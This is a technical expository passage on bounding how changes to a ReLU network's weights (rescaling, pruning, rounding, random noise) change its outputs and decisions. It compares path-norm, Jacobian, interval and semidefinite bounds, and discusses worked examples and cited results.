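All the bounds so far depend on the sizes of the weights, but a ReLU network can compute the same function with many different sets of weights. If we multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a number c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c, the network's output stays the same for every input. This is because the rectifier is positively homogeneous, so the neuron's activation becomes c times as large, and dividing the outgoing weights by c cancels this factor. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) call two networks "rescaling equivalent" if a series of these rescalings turns one into the other.

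### One function, different sensitivities

In a chain with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, the weights (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001) give the same output for every input. For an input of 1, adding 0.01 to the second weight raises the output from 1 to 1.01 in the first network and from 1 to 11 in the second. Adding 0.01 to the first weight instead gives 1.01 and 1.00001. Rescaling the neuron can therefore make the same absolute weight change affect the output a thousand times more or a thousand times less, depending on which weight changes, without altering the function the original network computes.

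Rescaling matters for the idea that a network generalizes well if its training loss hardly changes when its weights move a little. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that rescaling can make the second derivatives of the loss at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided they are not all zero initially. Rescaling doesn't change the function, or therefore its performance on new data. The volume of the region where the loss stays nearly constant can't distinguish these minima either, because it is infinite at every minimum they consider. In the chain, for example, the pairs of positive weights with a product between 0.99 and 1.01 form a strip of infinite area along a hyperbola.

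Rescaling also affects the weight changes that training makes. Suppose the input is 1, the step size is 0.01 and the loss falls by 1 for every unit the output rises. One gradient step takes the weights (1, 1) to (1.01, 1.01), with an output of 1.02, but it takes (1000, 0.001) to about (1000, 10), with an output of about 10,000. In the experiments in *Path-SGD*, randomly rescaling hidden neurons before training made ordinary gradient descent far worse on four image datasets. The Path-SGD method adjusts each weight's step so that equivalent networks remain equivalent after every update. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, instead choose a favourable rescaling before training. On CIFAR-10, their network needed two thirds as many epochs as the unscaled one to reach the same accuracy.

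### Scaling a layer and scaling a neuron

Rescaling every neuron in layer l by the same factor c changes W_l to cW_l and W_(l+1) to W_(l+1)/c, so the product of the spectral norms stays the same. If the weight perturbations scale along with the weights, the relative perturbations and the spectral-norm bound don't change either.

Scaling a single neuron is different. Consider a network with two layers,

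W_1 = diag(λ, 1) and W_2 = diag(1/λ, 1),

where diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The factors λ and 1/λ cancel, so for every positive λ the network just applies the rectifier to each input entry. Now add ε to the second neuron's outgoing weight. If the second input x_2 is positive, the output changes by εx_2, whatever the value of λ.

For λ of at least 1, the spectral norm of W_1 is λ, so the bound is ε · λ · ‖x‖. With x = (1, 1) and ε = 0.01, the error is 0.01, while the bound is 0.014 for λ = 1 and 14 for λ = 1000. The second neuron's weights and the change to them are the same in both cases. The bound grows only because another neuron in the layer has a large incoming weight. A value of λ below 1 causes the same problem for a change in the second neuron's incoming weight, since the norm of W_2 is then 1/λ. Frobenius norms don't help, because they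 are never smaller than spectral norms.

One remedy is to rescale the network before computing the bound. Any rescaling gives a valid bound if it applies to both the original and the perturbed weights, so one can choose the rescaling that gives the smallest bound. In the example that means setting λ to 1, but in a large network the best rescaling can be hard to find. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) avoid this search by measuring the weight change through quantities that rescaling does not affect.

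### Paths and their products

A path follows the network's connections from an input to an output, and its product is the product of the weights along it. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its incoming weights by c and divides its outgoing weights by c. A path through the neuron contains one weight of each kind, so its product stays the same. If the network has biases, there are also paths that start at hidden and output neurons, and the first factor in each of their products is the bias of the neuron where the path starts.

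The path products and the activation pattern together determine the output. A path is active if every rectifier along it is on. Each active path contributes its product times the input entry where it starts, or just its product if it starts at a bias. Each output is the sum of the contributions from the active paths that end there. In the earlier three-layer example with x = (2, 1), only the four paths through the second neuron of layer 2 are active, out of eight in total. The two that start at the first input have products 1 and 0.5, and the two that start at the second have products −1 and 1. The output is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0 = 3, as before.

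To compare two networks with the same connections, take the difference between the two products of each path and add up the absolute values over all paths. This sum, D, is the ℓ1-path-metric. Gonon and colleagues prove that the output error, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its entries, is at most

max(‖x‖_∞, 1) · D,

where ‖x‖_∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of x. The 1 is needed only for paths that start at a bias, so without biases the factor is ‖x‖_∞. The same number also limits the Euclidean length of the error, which never exceeds the sum of the absolute values.

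In the diagonal example, only two paths have nonzero products, and both products are 1 for every λ. Adding ε raises one of them to 1 + ε, so D = ε. For x = (1, 1), the bound equals the error. In the three-layer example, adding 0.1 to the top-left weight of W_1 changes two path products by 0.1 each. The largest input entry is 2, so the bound is 0.4, compared with an error of 0.2 and a spectral-norm bound of 0.71.

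The theorem requires that no weight or bias changes sign, although it may become zero. Otherwise the bound can fail. If both weights of the chain go from 1 to −1, the path product remains 1 and D is zero, but for an input of 1 the output drops from 1 to 0. Pruning that only deletes weights meets the condition, and so does rounding to the nearest point of a grid that contains zero. Random noise or a memory fault that flips a sign bit can violate it. One can still bound such a change in two stages, using an intermediate network in which every weight that changes sign is zero and all the others have their new values. The theorem applies to each stage, and the output error is at most the sum of the two bounds.

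### Why the bound holds

As long as no neuron switches on or off, the same paths stay active. The output then changes only through the products of the weights along those paths, and the bound follows from the triangle inequality. But neurons may switch as the weights move from their old values to their new ones, which makes the bound harder to derive.

Gonon and colleagues therefore move the weights gradually and split the route wherever a neuron switches on or off. A weight moving from w to w′ has absolute value |w|^(1−t) |w′|^t at time t, where t runs from 0 to 1. Between switches in earlier layers, every pre-activation is then smooth enough in t that it either stays at zero or crosses zero only finitely many times. So the route has finitely many pieces, and the simple bound holds on each.

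Adding up these bounds could give far more than D if path products rose and fell along the way. On the chosen route, a product with absolute value a at the start and b at the end has absolute value a^(1−t) b^t in between, so it never reverses direction and its changes over the pieces add up to exactly |a − b|. A straight line between the weights (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001) would instead take the product from 1 up to about 250 and back, whereas the chosen route keeps it at 1. The formula needs nonzero weights, but both sides of the inequality vary continuously with the weights, so the result extends to weights that are zero.

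### Skip connections, pooling and computation

The proof uses only the sum over active paths and the finite number of switches, so it covers any network without loops whose neurons are of suitable types, even if they don't form layers. A skip connection, which passes activations directly to a later layer, adds paths with fewer weights. Max-pooling passes on only the largest of several values, so only paths through that value are active. Average pooling of k values is a neuron that has no rectifier and whose incoming weights are all 1/k. The theorem therefore applies to standard image classifiers such as ResNets, which the bounds for plain layered networks don't cover. It does not apply to the attention mechanism in language models.

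A deep network has too many paths to list. Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number at about 10⁵³ for ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. But the path norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all path products, can be computed in one forward pass. One replaces every weight and bias with its absolute value, sets all inputs to 1 and adds up the outputs. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, show that for max-pooling, the pass must add the pooled values instead of selecting the largest.

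If no weight changes sign or grows in absolute value, the same is true of every path product. D is then the path norm of the original network minus that of the changed one, which takes two forward passes to compute. This covers pruning and rounding towards zero. Rounding to the nearest value makes some products larger and others smaller, so the difference between the norms can be less than D. If no weight changes sign, a third pass gives an upper limit on D. It computes the path norm of a network in which each weight has the smaller of its old and new absolute values. Subtracting this norm from each of the other two gives two differences, and D is at most their sum.

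### A pruning experiment

One can use the theorem to score weights when choosing which to delete. A weight's score is the sum, over all paths through it, of the absolute value of the product of the weights along the path. This is how much the path norm drops when one deletes that weight. If one deletes several weights, D is at most the sum of their scores. Both weights of the chain have a score of 1, whether they are (1, 1) or (1000, 0.001), whereas magnitude pruning would delete the 0.001 first. Multiplying each weight by the derivative of the path norm with respect to it gives all the scores at once. For ResNet-18 this took 32 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for magnitudes.

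Gonon and colleagues tested the score on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. They deleted a fixed share of the weights in one step, reset the remaining ones to their values after the first 5 epochs of training, and retrained the network for 85 epochs. They also repeated the procedure with a random rescaling just before pruning. Each basic block of the network contains two consecutive convolutional layers. For every channel between these layers, they multiplied the incoming weights by a factor chosen at random from 1, 128 and 4096, and divided the outgoing weights by the same factor. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly, which was 67.7 percent for the unpruned network.

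| Weights deleted | Path score, with or without rescaling | Magnitude | Magnitude after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6 | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| 20% | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| 40% | 68.6 | 68.8 | 63.1 |
| 60% | 67.9 | 68.2 | 57.5 |
| 80% | 66.0 | 66.5 | 15.8 |

The rescaling makes the outgoing weights of many channels tiny, so magnitude pruning deletes those weights first and cuts off whole channels. The path score selects the same weights as before. Gonon and colleagues describe the two methods as equally accurate without rescaling, although magnitude pruning was more accurate by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points at every level. The path score therefore protects against an extreme rescaling that someone would have to apply deliberately, but it gave no advantage on the network as trained. Every network was retrained for 85 epochs, so the experiment also doesn't show how close the bound is to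 the output error right after pruning.

### What the bound costs

For layered networks, the path bound improves on the 2022 bound by Gonon and colleagues. Consider a network with L layers, at most d neurons per layer and no biases. Suppose the absolute values of the weights in each row of each matrix add up to at most R, with R at least 1, and no weight changes by more than δ. Then D is at most L · d² · R^(L−1) · δ. If the largest input entry is at least 1, the resulting bound is at least L times smaller than the earlier one.

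The path norm of a layered network with one output and no biases is at most the product of the layers' largest row sums, and a suitable rescaling makes the two equal, as *Path-SGD* and the toolkit paper both explain. The path norm is therefore the smallest value this product can take over all rescalings. A bound from spectral norms may still be far smaller, because row sums can be much larger than spectral norms.

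The path bound can be much larger than the spectral-norm bound. An example is a network with ten layers of width 100 in which every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, with the signs arranged so that the rows of each matrix are perpendicular. Each matrix then has spectral norm 1, but each of its rows has an absolute sum of 10. The path norm is 10¹², because each of the 100 outputs contributes 10¹⁰. Reducing all the weights of one layer by 1 percent gives D = 10¹⁰. If the input entries lie between −1 and 1, the spectral-norm bound limits the length of the output error to 0.1, so the absolute values of its 100 entries add up to at most 1, while the path bound on the same sum is 10¹⁰. If the ten layers are identity matrices instead, only 100 paths have nonzero products, the same reduction gives D = 1, and the path bound is exact when all the inputs are 1.

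Trained networks also have enormous path norms. In their toolkit paper, Gonon and colleagues report a path norm of 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a standard ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For deeper ResNets, the path norm exceeded the largest value a 32-bit floating-point number can hold, about 3 × 10³⁸. Reducing the weights and biases of the last layer by 1 percent changes every class score by exactly 1 percent, but for ResNet-18 the path bound on that change is at least 10²⁸. Nineteen rounds of pruning and retraining reduced the path norm to about 10¹⁷, still far too large for a useful bound.

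The square root of the sum of the squared path products is only about 250 for the same ResNet-18. But the theorem fails if we simply measure D this way. If n parallel paths each add δ to the same output, the output changes by nδ, while the square root of the sum of squares is only √n · δ. Gonon and colleagues leave open whether a useful bound of this kind exists.

The path norm is so large partly because it adds absolute values, whereas positive and negative products largely cancel in the actual output. It also includes every path, as if a single input could switch on all the neurons at once. For example, a max-pooling neuron with nine inputs passes on only one of them, but the sum includes the paths through all nine.

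## Tighter bounds from active units and actual inputs

Norm-based bounds are loose partly because they cover every combination of active neurons, even though a given input produces only one. If we know which neurons are active, we can multiply the weight matrices before taking a norm, so the bound accounts for cancellation between layers.

### A network with a fixed activation pattern

The activation pattern of an input is the record of which rectifiers are on and which are off. For each hidden layer, let D_l be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Then h_l = D_l z_l, and the output is

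z_L = W_L D_(L-1) W_(L-1) ⋯ D_1 W_1 x.

Each D_l sets the rows of W_l for inactive neurons to zero, so the network multiplies all inputs with the same activation pattern by the same matrix. In the three-layer example with x = (2, 1), only the first neuron of layer 2 is inactive. The matrix is (1.5, 0), which gives the output of 3.

The later part of this product describes how an error in layer l reaches the output. It is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to z_l:

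J_l = W_L D_(L-1) W_(L-1) ⋯ W_(l+1) D_l,

where J_L is the identity. A weight change U_l adds U_l h_(l-1) to the pre-activations of layer l. Adding up the effects of all layers gives the first-order output error,

Σ_l J_l U_l h_(l-1).

This sum is the exact error if only one layer changes and no rectifier switches, but it is only an estimate if several layers change. For example, it gives 0.2 − 0.1875 = 0.0125 instead of zero in the earlier case where the changes to W_1 and W_3 cancel exactly. Replacing h_(l-1) with the perturbed activations ĥ_(l-1) makes the sum exact for several layers too, as long as no rectifier switches.

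Taking norms turns each term into ‖J_l‖₂ ‖U_l‖₂ ‖h_(l-1)‖. In the example, J_1 = (1, 1), which has length √2. For a change in W_1 of norm 0.1, the bound is

√2 × 0.1 × √5 ≈ 0.32.

Raising only the top-left weight by 0.1 changes the output by 0.20, while the bound from the product of spectral norms is 0.71. The Jacobian bound can't be smaller and still cover every U_1 of norm 0.1, because one such U_1 changes the output by 0.32. It raises both weights on the first input by 0.063 and both weights on the second by 0.032.

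### When rectifiers switch

A neuron can't switch on or off if its pre-activation changes by less than its distance from zero. In the example, the first neuron of layer 2 has a pre-activation of −1 and incoming weights (1, −1). A change U_1 in W_1 with norm t moves this pre-activation by at most √2 × √5 × t, or 3.16t, so the neuron stays off if t is below 0.316. The other three hidden neurons can switch only at larger values of t, so the Jacobian bound holds for every U_1 with norm below 0.316. In a deeper network, one has to check the layers in order, because each layer's limit assumes that no neuron in an earlier layer has switched.

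Beyond that point the Jacobian formula can fail. For example, raising the top-left weight of W_1 by 2 switches the neuron on and changes the output by 7, but the formula gives 6.3.

There is an exact version that allows for switching. When a pre-activation moves from z to ẑ, the activation changes by s(ẑ − z) for some number s between 0 and 1. The factor s is 1 if the neuron is on both times and 0 if it is off both times. If the neuron switches, s is the share of the movement that lies above zero. For a move from −0.3 to 0.5, it is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Let S_l be the diagonal matrix of these factors for layer l. The split with Uĥ then gives, without any approximation,

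ẑ_L − z_L = Σ_l W_L S_(L-1) W_(L-1) ⋯ W_(l+1) S_l U_l ĥ_(l-1).

One rarely knows the factors in advance, but a bound needs only the largest norm the product can have. The norm is convex in each factor, so it reaches its maximum when every factor is 0 or 1, and it is enough to check the patterns of on and off neurons. In the example, this gives the factor of 2 and the bound of 0.45 found earlier, and the factor remains valid for larger changes. Neurons that provably stay on or off need no checking, but twenty uncertain neurons already have about a million patterns.

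### Why the product needs its masks

It is tempting to skip the activation patterns and use the norm of the plain product W_L ⋯ W_(l+1). This is valid for linear networks but not for ReLU networks. In the three-layer example the shortcut happens to be safe, since W_3W_2 = (2, 0) is longer than J_1 = (1, 1). A different choice of weights shows the problem:

W_2 with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1.1)

W_3 = (1, −1)

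h_1 = (1.05, 1).

The plain product W_3W_2 is (0, 0.1), with norm 0.1, because the two neurons of layer 2 compute almost the same thing and the last layer subtracts one from the other. But their pre-activations are 0.05 and −0.05, so the ReLU sets the second neuron's output to zero and the subtraction no longer cancels the first. The product with the mask is (1, −1), with norm 1.41. Raising the first entry of h_1 by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01, ten times the bound of 0.001 given by the plain product's norm.

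The product of the separate norms, ‖W_3‖₂ ‖W_2‖₂, doesn't have this problem, because switching neurons off can't increase the norm of either matrix, though it can increase the norm of the matrix product W_3 W_2.

### From Jacobians to a guarantee

Another advantage of the Jacobian form is that, for random weight changes, it does not involve the spectral norm of the noise. Suppose the entries of U_l are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For a fixed input, U_l h_(l-1) then has independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ‖h_(l-1)‖. Multiplying it by one row of J_l gives a Gaussian number whose standard deviation is σ‖h_(l-1)‖ times the length of that row. In the three-layer example, to first order, noise in the three layers changes the output with standard deviations of about 3.2σ, 4.5σ and 1.5σ, or 5.7σ in total.

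*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) uses this calculation to bound a network's error rate on new data without a product of spectral norms. The noise also changes the activations and the Jacobians, and may switch neurons on or off, so the proof works upward from the first layer. Each layer requires upper limits on the length of the activation vector and the size of the Jacobians, and a lower limit on the distance of the pre-activations from zero.

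Suppose these limits hold for the first l layers and the noise has not switched any of their neurons. The noise then passes through those layers linearly, and a Gaussian tail bound limits how far the pre-activations of layer l+1 can move. If this bound is smaller than each pre-activation's distance from zero, no neuron in layer l+1 switches either, and the argument continues with the next layer.

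The limits come from the training data, so they might not hold for new inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the limits hold, in a weaker form, for most new inputs. The proof extends one set of limits at a time, because each set guarantees the stability that the next set depends on. Every step adds to the bound on the error rate, which therefore contains an extra factor proportional to the depth.

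The bound assumes that on every training example, every hidden pre-activation is at least some fixed distance from zero. It grows in inverse proportion to the smallest such distance, so it can be very large. A network with ten hidden layers of 40 neurons has 24 million pre-activations over 60,000 training images. If they were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the smallest would be about 0.00000004 from zero.

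Switching a neuron that close to zero barely affects the output, because its activation changes by no more than its pre-activation does. But the switch changes the Jacobian abruptly. If the first neuron of layer 2 in the example switched on, J_1 would change from (1, 1) to (2, 0), however small the change in its pre-activation. Nagarajan and Kolter avoid such jumps by ruling out switching, and suggest allowing a small share of neurons to switch as future work.

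They measured the quantities in their bound for networks of width 40 trained on MNIST. The terms that don't involve the pre-activations' distance from zero were mostly between 1 and 100 and grew with depth D as 1.57^D. The corresponding term with spectral norms reached 1,000 to 100,000 and grew as 2.15^D. Over 28 layers, the second rate produces about 6,600 times as much growth as the first. But the term with the smallest pre-activation was so large that the complete bound was orders of magnitude worse than earlier ones, except in an experiment with 28 layers. Ignoring the half of each layer's neurons with pre-activations closest to zero would reduce that term to about 100, but the result would no longer be a valid bound.

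### A first-order replacement for the spectral lemma

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the Jacobian, but drops the terms that Nagarajan and Kolter worked to control. In one of its theorems, the first-order output error replaces the perturbation lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues. A network with K classes has K outputs, so for a given input only K directions in a layer's weight space affect the output to first order. Yi and colleagues therefore use noise with a smaller variance in those directions than in the rest.

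In the bound on the error rate, this replaces the factor d · ln(Ld) under the square root with K, where d is the width, L the number of layers and K the number of classes. For ten layers of width 1,000 and ten classes, the factor falls from about 9,200 to 10, which makes the bound about 30 times smaller. The product of spectral norms remains because Yi and colleagues use it to bound the size of the Jacobian. The gain comes entirely from the first-order expansion. Another of their theorems still uses the lemma and has a factor of d² instead, which makes the bound about ten times larger than the original for the same network.

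The proof writes the output change as the first-order sum plus a remainder, then omits the remainder in the next line, so the result is an approximation, not a bound. For example, in the earlier network with one neuron in each of two layers, the limit in the proof is 0.40, but the error is 0.41.

Another gap remains even when the noise is small. The argument that Yi and colleagues take from Neyshabur and colleagues requires the same noise to be harmless for every input at once, but the K directions come from the Jacobian at a single input. For example, noise in the weights of one linear neuron with 1,000 inputs changes the output by about σB for a typical input of length B, but by about 32σB for the worst input of that length. Nagarajan and Kolter avoid this problem with a different version of the PAC-Bayes argument, which only needs the noise to be harmless for each input separately.

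### Interval bounds for a region of inputs

A safety guarantee usually covers inputs with many different activation patterns. One approach is to compute an interval for each neuron that contains its value for all these inputs. In *Weight-Rounding Error in Deep Neural Networks*, Šíma and Vidnerová do this for networks with rounded weights and inputs between 0 and 1, computing one interval for each neuron's activation and another for its error. They get the error interval by applying the split with Uh to one neuron at a time, with every term at its most extreme value.

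The method does not account for how errors are related. Suppose two neurons always have the same error, somewhere between 0 and 0.1, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The errors cancel, but the interval for the result is [−0.1, 0.1]. In general, the width of a neuron's error interval is the sum of the previous layer's widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, plus the effect of the neuron's own weight changes. Interval bounds therefore grow much like the row-sum bounds.

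Šíma and Vidnerová tested the method on a digit classifier with hidden layers of 2,000 and 1,000 neurons, after rounding its weights to 16 bits. The intervals grew quickly:

| Layer | Narrowest error interval | Widest error interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0016 to 0.0028 | −0.014 to 0.016 |
| 2 | −2.07 to 2.06 | −2.63 to 2.66 |
| 3 (output) | −57.6 to 58.6 | −84.9 to 85.2 |

The bounds for the ten outputs add up to at least 580. The largest total error on any of the 70,000 MNIST images was 0.033. Inputs that don't look like digits could cause larger errors, so the bounds may be tighter than this comparison suggests, but Šíma and Vidnerová consider them unusable in practice.

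Finding the largest error exactly is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

Their alternative, AppMax, looks for the largest error near a known data point. It considers all inputs that have the same activation pattern as that point in both the original and the rounded network. Both networks are linear on this set, with masked products of the weights as coefficients, so linear programming can find the largest error. The table shows the results for 10,000 test images at different precisions, with errors summed over the ten outputs.

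| Bits per weight | Largest error on the images | Largest error found by AppMax | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.025 | 0.093 | 98.30% |
| 12 | 0.61 | 1.05 | 98.30% |
| 8 | 8.2 | 17.6 | 98.30% |
| 6 | 40 | 86 | 98.30% |
| 4 | 301 | 479 | 24.85% |

AppMax finds errors up to almost four times as large as those on the images themselves. But it examines only the regions around the chosen images, so its result is a lower limit on the worst error over all inputs, whereas the interval bound is an upper limit. For 16-bit weights, the worst error is between about 0.1 and several hundred.

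The search took about 8 seconds per image for this network and 250 seconds for a convolutional network with far more neurons. In the larger network, the largest error it found was 0.0148, only slightly above the 0.0135 found on the images themselves, because more neurons divide the input space into smaller regions.

### Semidefinite programming

Intervals treat the original and the compressed network almost as if they were unrelated. Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, keep the connection by describing both networks with quadratic inequalities. If a neuron has pre-activation y and activation a, then a ≥ 0, a ≥ y and a(a − y) = 0. Let ŷ and â be the corresponding values in the compressed network. Because a ≥ 0 and â ≥ ŷ, the product a(â − ŷ) can't be negative, and neither can â(a − y). Adding these two products and subtracting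 the two that equal zero gives

(a − â)² ≤ (a − â)(y − ŷ).

This implies that |a − â| ≤ |y − ŷ|, which is the Lipschitz property, and that the activations can only move in the same direction as the pre-activations.

To prove an upper bound on the squared output error, one weights all these inequalities with nonnegative multipliers chosen so that the weighted sum implies the bound. Finding the multipliers that give the smallest bound is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that standard software can solve. The bound holds for every input in a given box. It can still exceed the largest actual squared error, because it also covers values that satisfy the weighted sum but that no real network produces.

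Li and colleagues tested the method on random networks with one input, one output and one to four hidden layers of ten neurons. When they compared two unrelated networks, they report that the natural logarithm of the ratio of the squared bound to the squared error was at most 2 for most inputs, which means the bound was at most about 2.7 times the error for those inputs. For quantized networks with two hidden layers, the largest bound tended to be close to the largest observed error. The bounds became looser as the number of neurons, inputs or outputs grew.

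Network size is the main obstacle, because the running time grows as the sixth power of the number of neurons and the memory as the fourth. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the running time by 64 and the memory by 16. The digit classifier that Šíma and Vidnerová tested has 3,000 hidden neurons, 75 times as many as the largest random network here, so it would take about 180 billion times as long at this rate.

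### Random noise does not make exact answers easy

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so the hard cases might depend on finely tuned weights that never occur in practice. If so, adding a little random noise to the weights would make the problem easy. The simplex method for linear programming behaves this way. It is slow on contrived problems but fast on average after a small random change to any problem.

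*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that noise doesn't help in this way for ReLU networks. The task is to decide whether a network's output stays below a threshold for every input in a box. Checking whether an output error stays below a limit is a task of this kind, because a ReLU network can compute the error. An adversary picks the network, and Gaussian noise then changes every weight and bias. Under the standard assumption that randomized algorithms can't solve all NP problems efficiently, no method that always answers correctly has a polynomial expected running time for every such network. This is true even for networks with one hidden layer, when the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005).

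The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold. Soltanalian uses four ReLU neurons per clause, arranged so that the network's largest possible output is one third of the number of clauses that can hold at once. By a known theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all hold together from formulas in which at least a tenth of the clauses fail however the variables are set. The largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between these values leaves a gap of at least m/60 on either side.

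A weight-perturbation bound then shows that the noise is unlikely to close this gap. The bound uses the split with Uh and the Lipschitz property, so it holds whichever neurons switch. Changing a weight or bias moves the output by at most twice the size of the change. The network has at most 14m + 4 weights and biases, and the bound on their combined effect averages about 0.009m, compared with a gap of about 0.017m. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), so a fast exact method for noisy networks would solve the original logical problem. This crude bound is enough here because the network has only one hidden layer and both the gap and the noise grow in proportion to m.

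The theorem only rules out a method that is fast for every starting network, so it doesn't settle whether trained networks are usually hard to verify. It also applies only to exact answers. An efficient method can still compute upper bounds, such as those from intervals or semidefinite programming, but these may sometimes fail to settle the question.

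## How large a weight change must be to alter a decision

A bound on the output error limits how far a classifier's scores can move, but the classifier's decision depends only on which score is highest. If a weight change raises every score by the same large amount, the decision stays the same. An error bound guarantees that the decision won't change if the bound is small enough compared with the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

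### From output error to a change of class

Suppose the predicted class t has margin γ and a weight change lets another class w catch up with it. Let a_t and a_w be the changes in the two scores. The scores were at least γ apart, so a_w − a_t must be at least γ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a_w − a_t is at most √2 times √(a_t² + a_w²), and therefore at most √2 times the length of the output error. The class can change only if

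‖ẑ_L − z_L‖ ≥ γ/√2.

The threshold cannot be higher than γ/√2, because an error of exactly that size produces a tie when it lowers the top score by γ/2 and raises the runner-up by γ/2.

If each score changes by at most τ, the predicted class cannot change when the margin γ exceeds 2τ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this condition to check a pruned network in place of the original. It derives τ from a layer-by-layer pruning bound, and a result for the pruned network carries over to the original if it holds by a margin of 2τ.

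Combining the threshold γ/√2 with the sharper spectral bound gives a condition under which the class cannot change:

‖x‖ · P · [(1 + r_1) ⋯ (1 + r_L) − 1] < γ/√2.

For ten layers of spectral norm 1, an input of length 1 and a margin of 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.141. All ten layers can each change by up to about 1.3 percent of their norm, or one layer alone can change by up to about 14 percent. If the norms are 2 and the margin is still 0.2, P is 1,024 and the limit falls to about 0.0014 percent per layer.

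That drop is so steep partly because the margin stays at 0.2 while the largest possible output grows to 1,024. If the margin grew in proportion, to about 205, the limit would again be 1.3 percent. The limit depends on the ratio of γ/√2 to ‖x‖ · P, which is at most 1 because the margin can't exceed √2 times the length of the output. Even with the largest possible margin, the condition allows ten layers to change by at most 7.2 percent each.

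When the last layer is unchanged, the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of W_L can replace √2 ‖W_L‖₂, which gives a better condition. This works because the gap between the two scores depends on the last activations only through that difference. For example, suppose the three-layer worked example has a second output with weights (1, 1). For x = (2, 1), the scores are 3 and 1.5, so the margin is 1.5. The rows (1, 2) and (1, 1) differ by (0, 1), which has length 1, while √2 ‖W_3‖₂ is 3.7. Using the smaller value raises the limit on the norm of a change in W_1 from 0.13 to 0.47.

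### Limits on each weight separately

Rounding limits the change in each weight, not the norm of the whole change. Tsai and colleagues therefore let every weight in a layer move by up to ε and bound the change in the gap between two scores. If only layer k changes, and k is not the last layer, their limit is

ε · ‖h_(k-1)‖₁ · R_(k+1) ⋯ R_(L-1) · ‖v_t − v_w‖₁.

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, R_m is the largest row sum of absolute weights in W_m, and v_t and v_w are the rows of W_L for the two classes. Each pre-activation of layer k changes by at most ε ‖h_(k-1)‖₁, and each later layer m multiplies the largest error by at most R_m. For a change in the last layer, the limit is 2ε ‖h_(L-1)‖₁, as before.

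In the example with two outputs, a change in W_1 moves the gap by at most ε × 3 × 2 × 1 = 6ε, so the predicted class cannot change if ε is below 0.25. A change in W_3 moves the gap by at most 2ε × 1.5 = 3ε, so the limit is 0.5. This second limit is exact because lowering the first class's weight on the active neuron from 2 to 1.5 and raising the second's from 1 to 1.5 gives both classes a score of 2.25.

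Their theorem for changes in all layers sums one such term per layer, replacing ‖h_(k-1)‖₁ with limits on the perturbed activations. Those limits contain the mistake described earlier and need the same correction. The theorem also defines its terms with the largest column sum of each matrix, whereas the proof uses the largest row sum, and only row sums give a valid bound. For example, a single neuron that adds 100 inputs with weights of 1 has column sums of 1, but an error of 0.01 in every input can change its output by 1.

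Row sums can give a much better or a much worse limit than spectral norms. The table shows the limits for a network with ten layers of width 100 when every weight in the first layer can change by up to ε. The input has Euclidean length 1, so the absolute values of its entries add up to at most 10, and the margin is 0.2.

| Later layers | Change in the gap, row sums | Safe ε | Change in the gap, spectral norms | Safe ε |
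|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrices | 20ε | 0.01 | 141ε | 0.0014 |
| Weights of ±0.1, perpendicular rows | 10¹⁰ ε | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 141ε | 0.0014 |

The spectral bound must cover the case where every weight in a layer changes by ε with the same sign, and that change has spectral norm 100ε. This makes the spectral bound weaker than the row-sum bound for identity layers. In the other network, the one from the comparison with path norms, the row sums are 10, which makes the row-sum bound useless.

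Tsai and colleagues also trained a network with their bound as a penalty, together with a penalty on the row and column sums. They then used 200 gradient steps to search for harmful weight changes. Over the range of change sizes they tried, the area under this network's accuracy curve was about twice that of a network with standard training. The search gives only an upper limit on robustness, since a better search might find more harmful changes. Rounding the weights to 2 bits also reduced accuracy by only a third as much as it did with standard training. So a bound can be useful in training even when it is too loose, or not quite valid, as a guarantee.

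*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, by Weng, Zhao and colleagues, gives a tighter certificate for changes in individual weights. If a neuron's pre-activation y can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, its activation lies between the parallel lines αy and α(y − l), where α = u/(u − l). Substituting these lines layer by layer bounds every score by linear functions of the changed weights. The method searches for the largest weight change ε at which the lower bound for the predicted class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. These bounds account for cancellation between layers, which a product of norms does not, and they remain valid when rectifiers switch on or off.

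Weng and colleagues add interval bounds to handle changes in several layers. Their printed formula for the lower limit has a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, so the limit can rise as ε grows.

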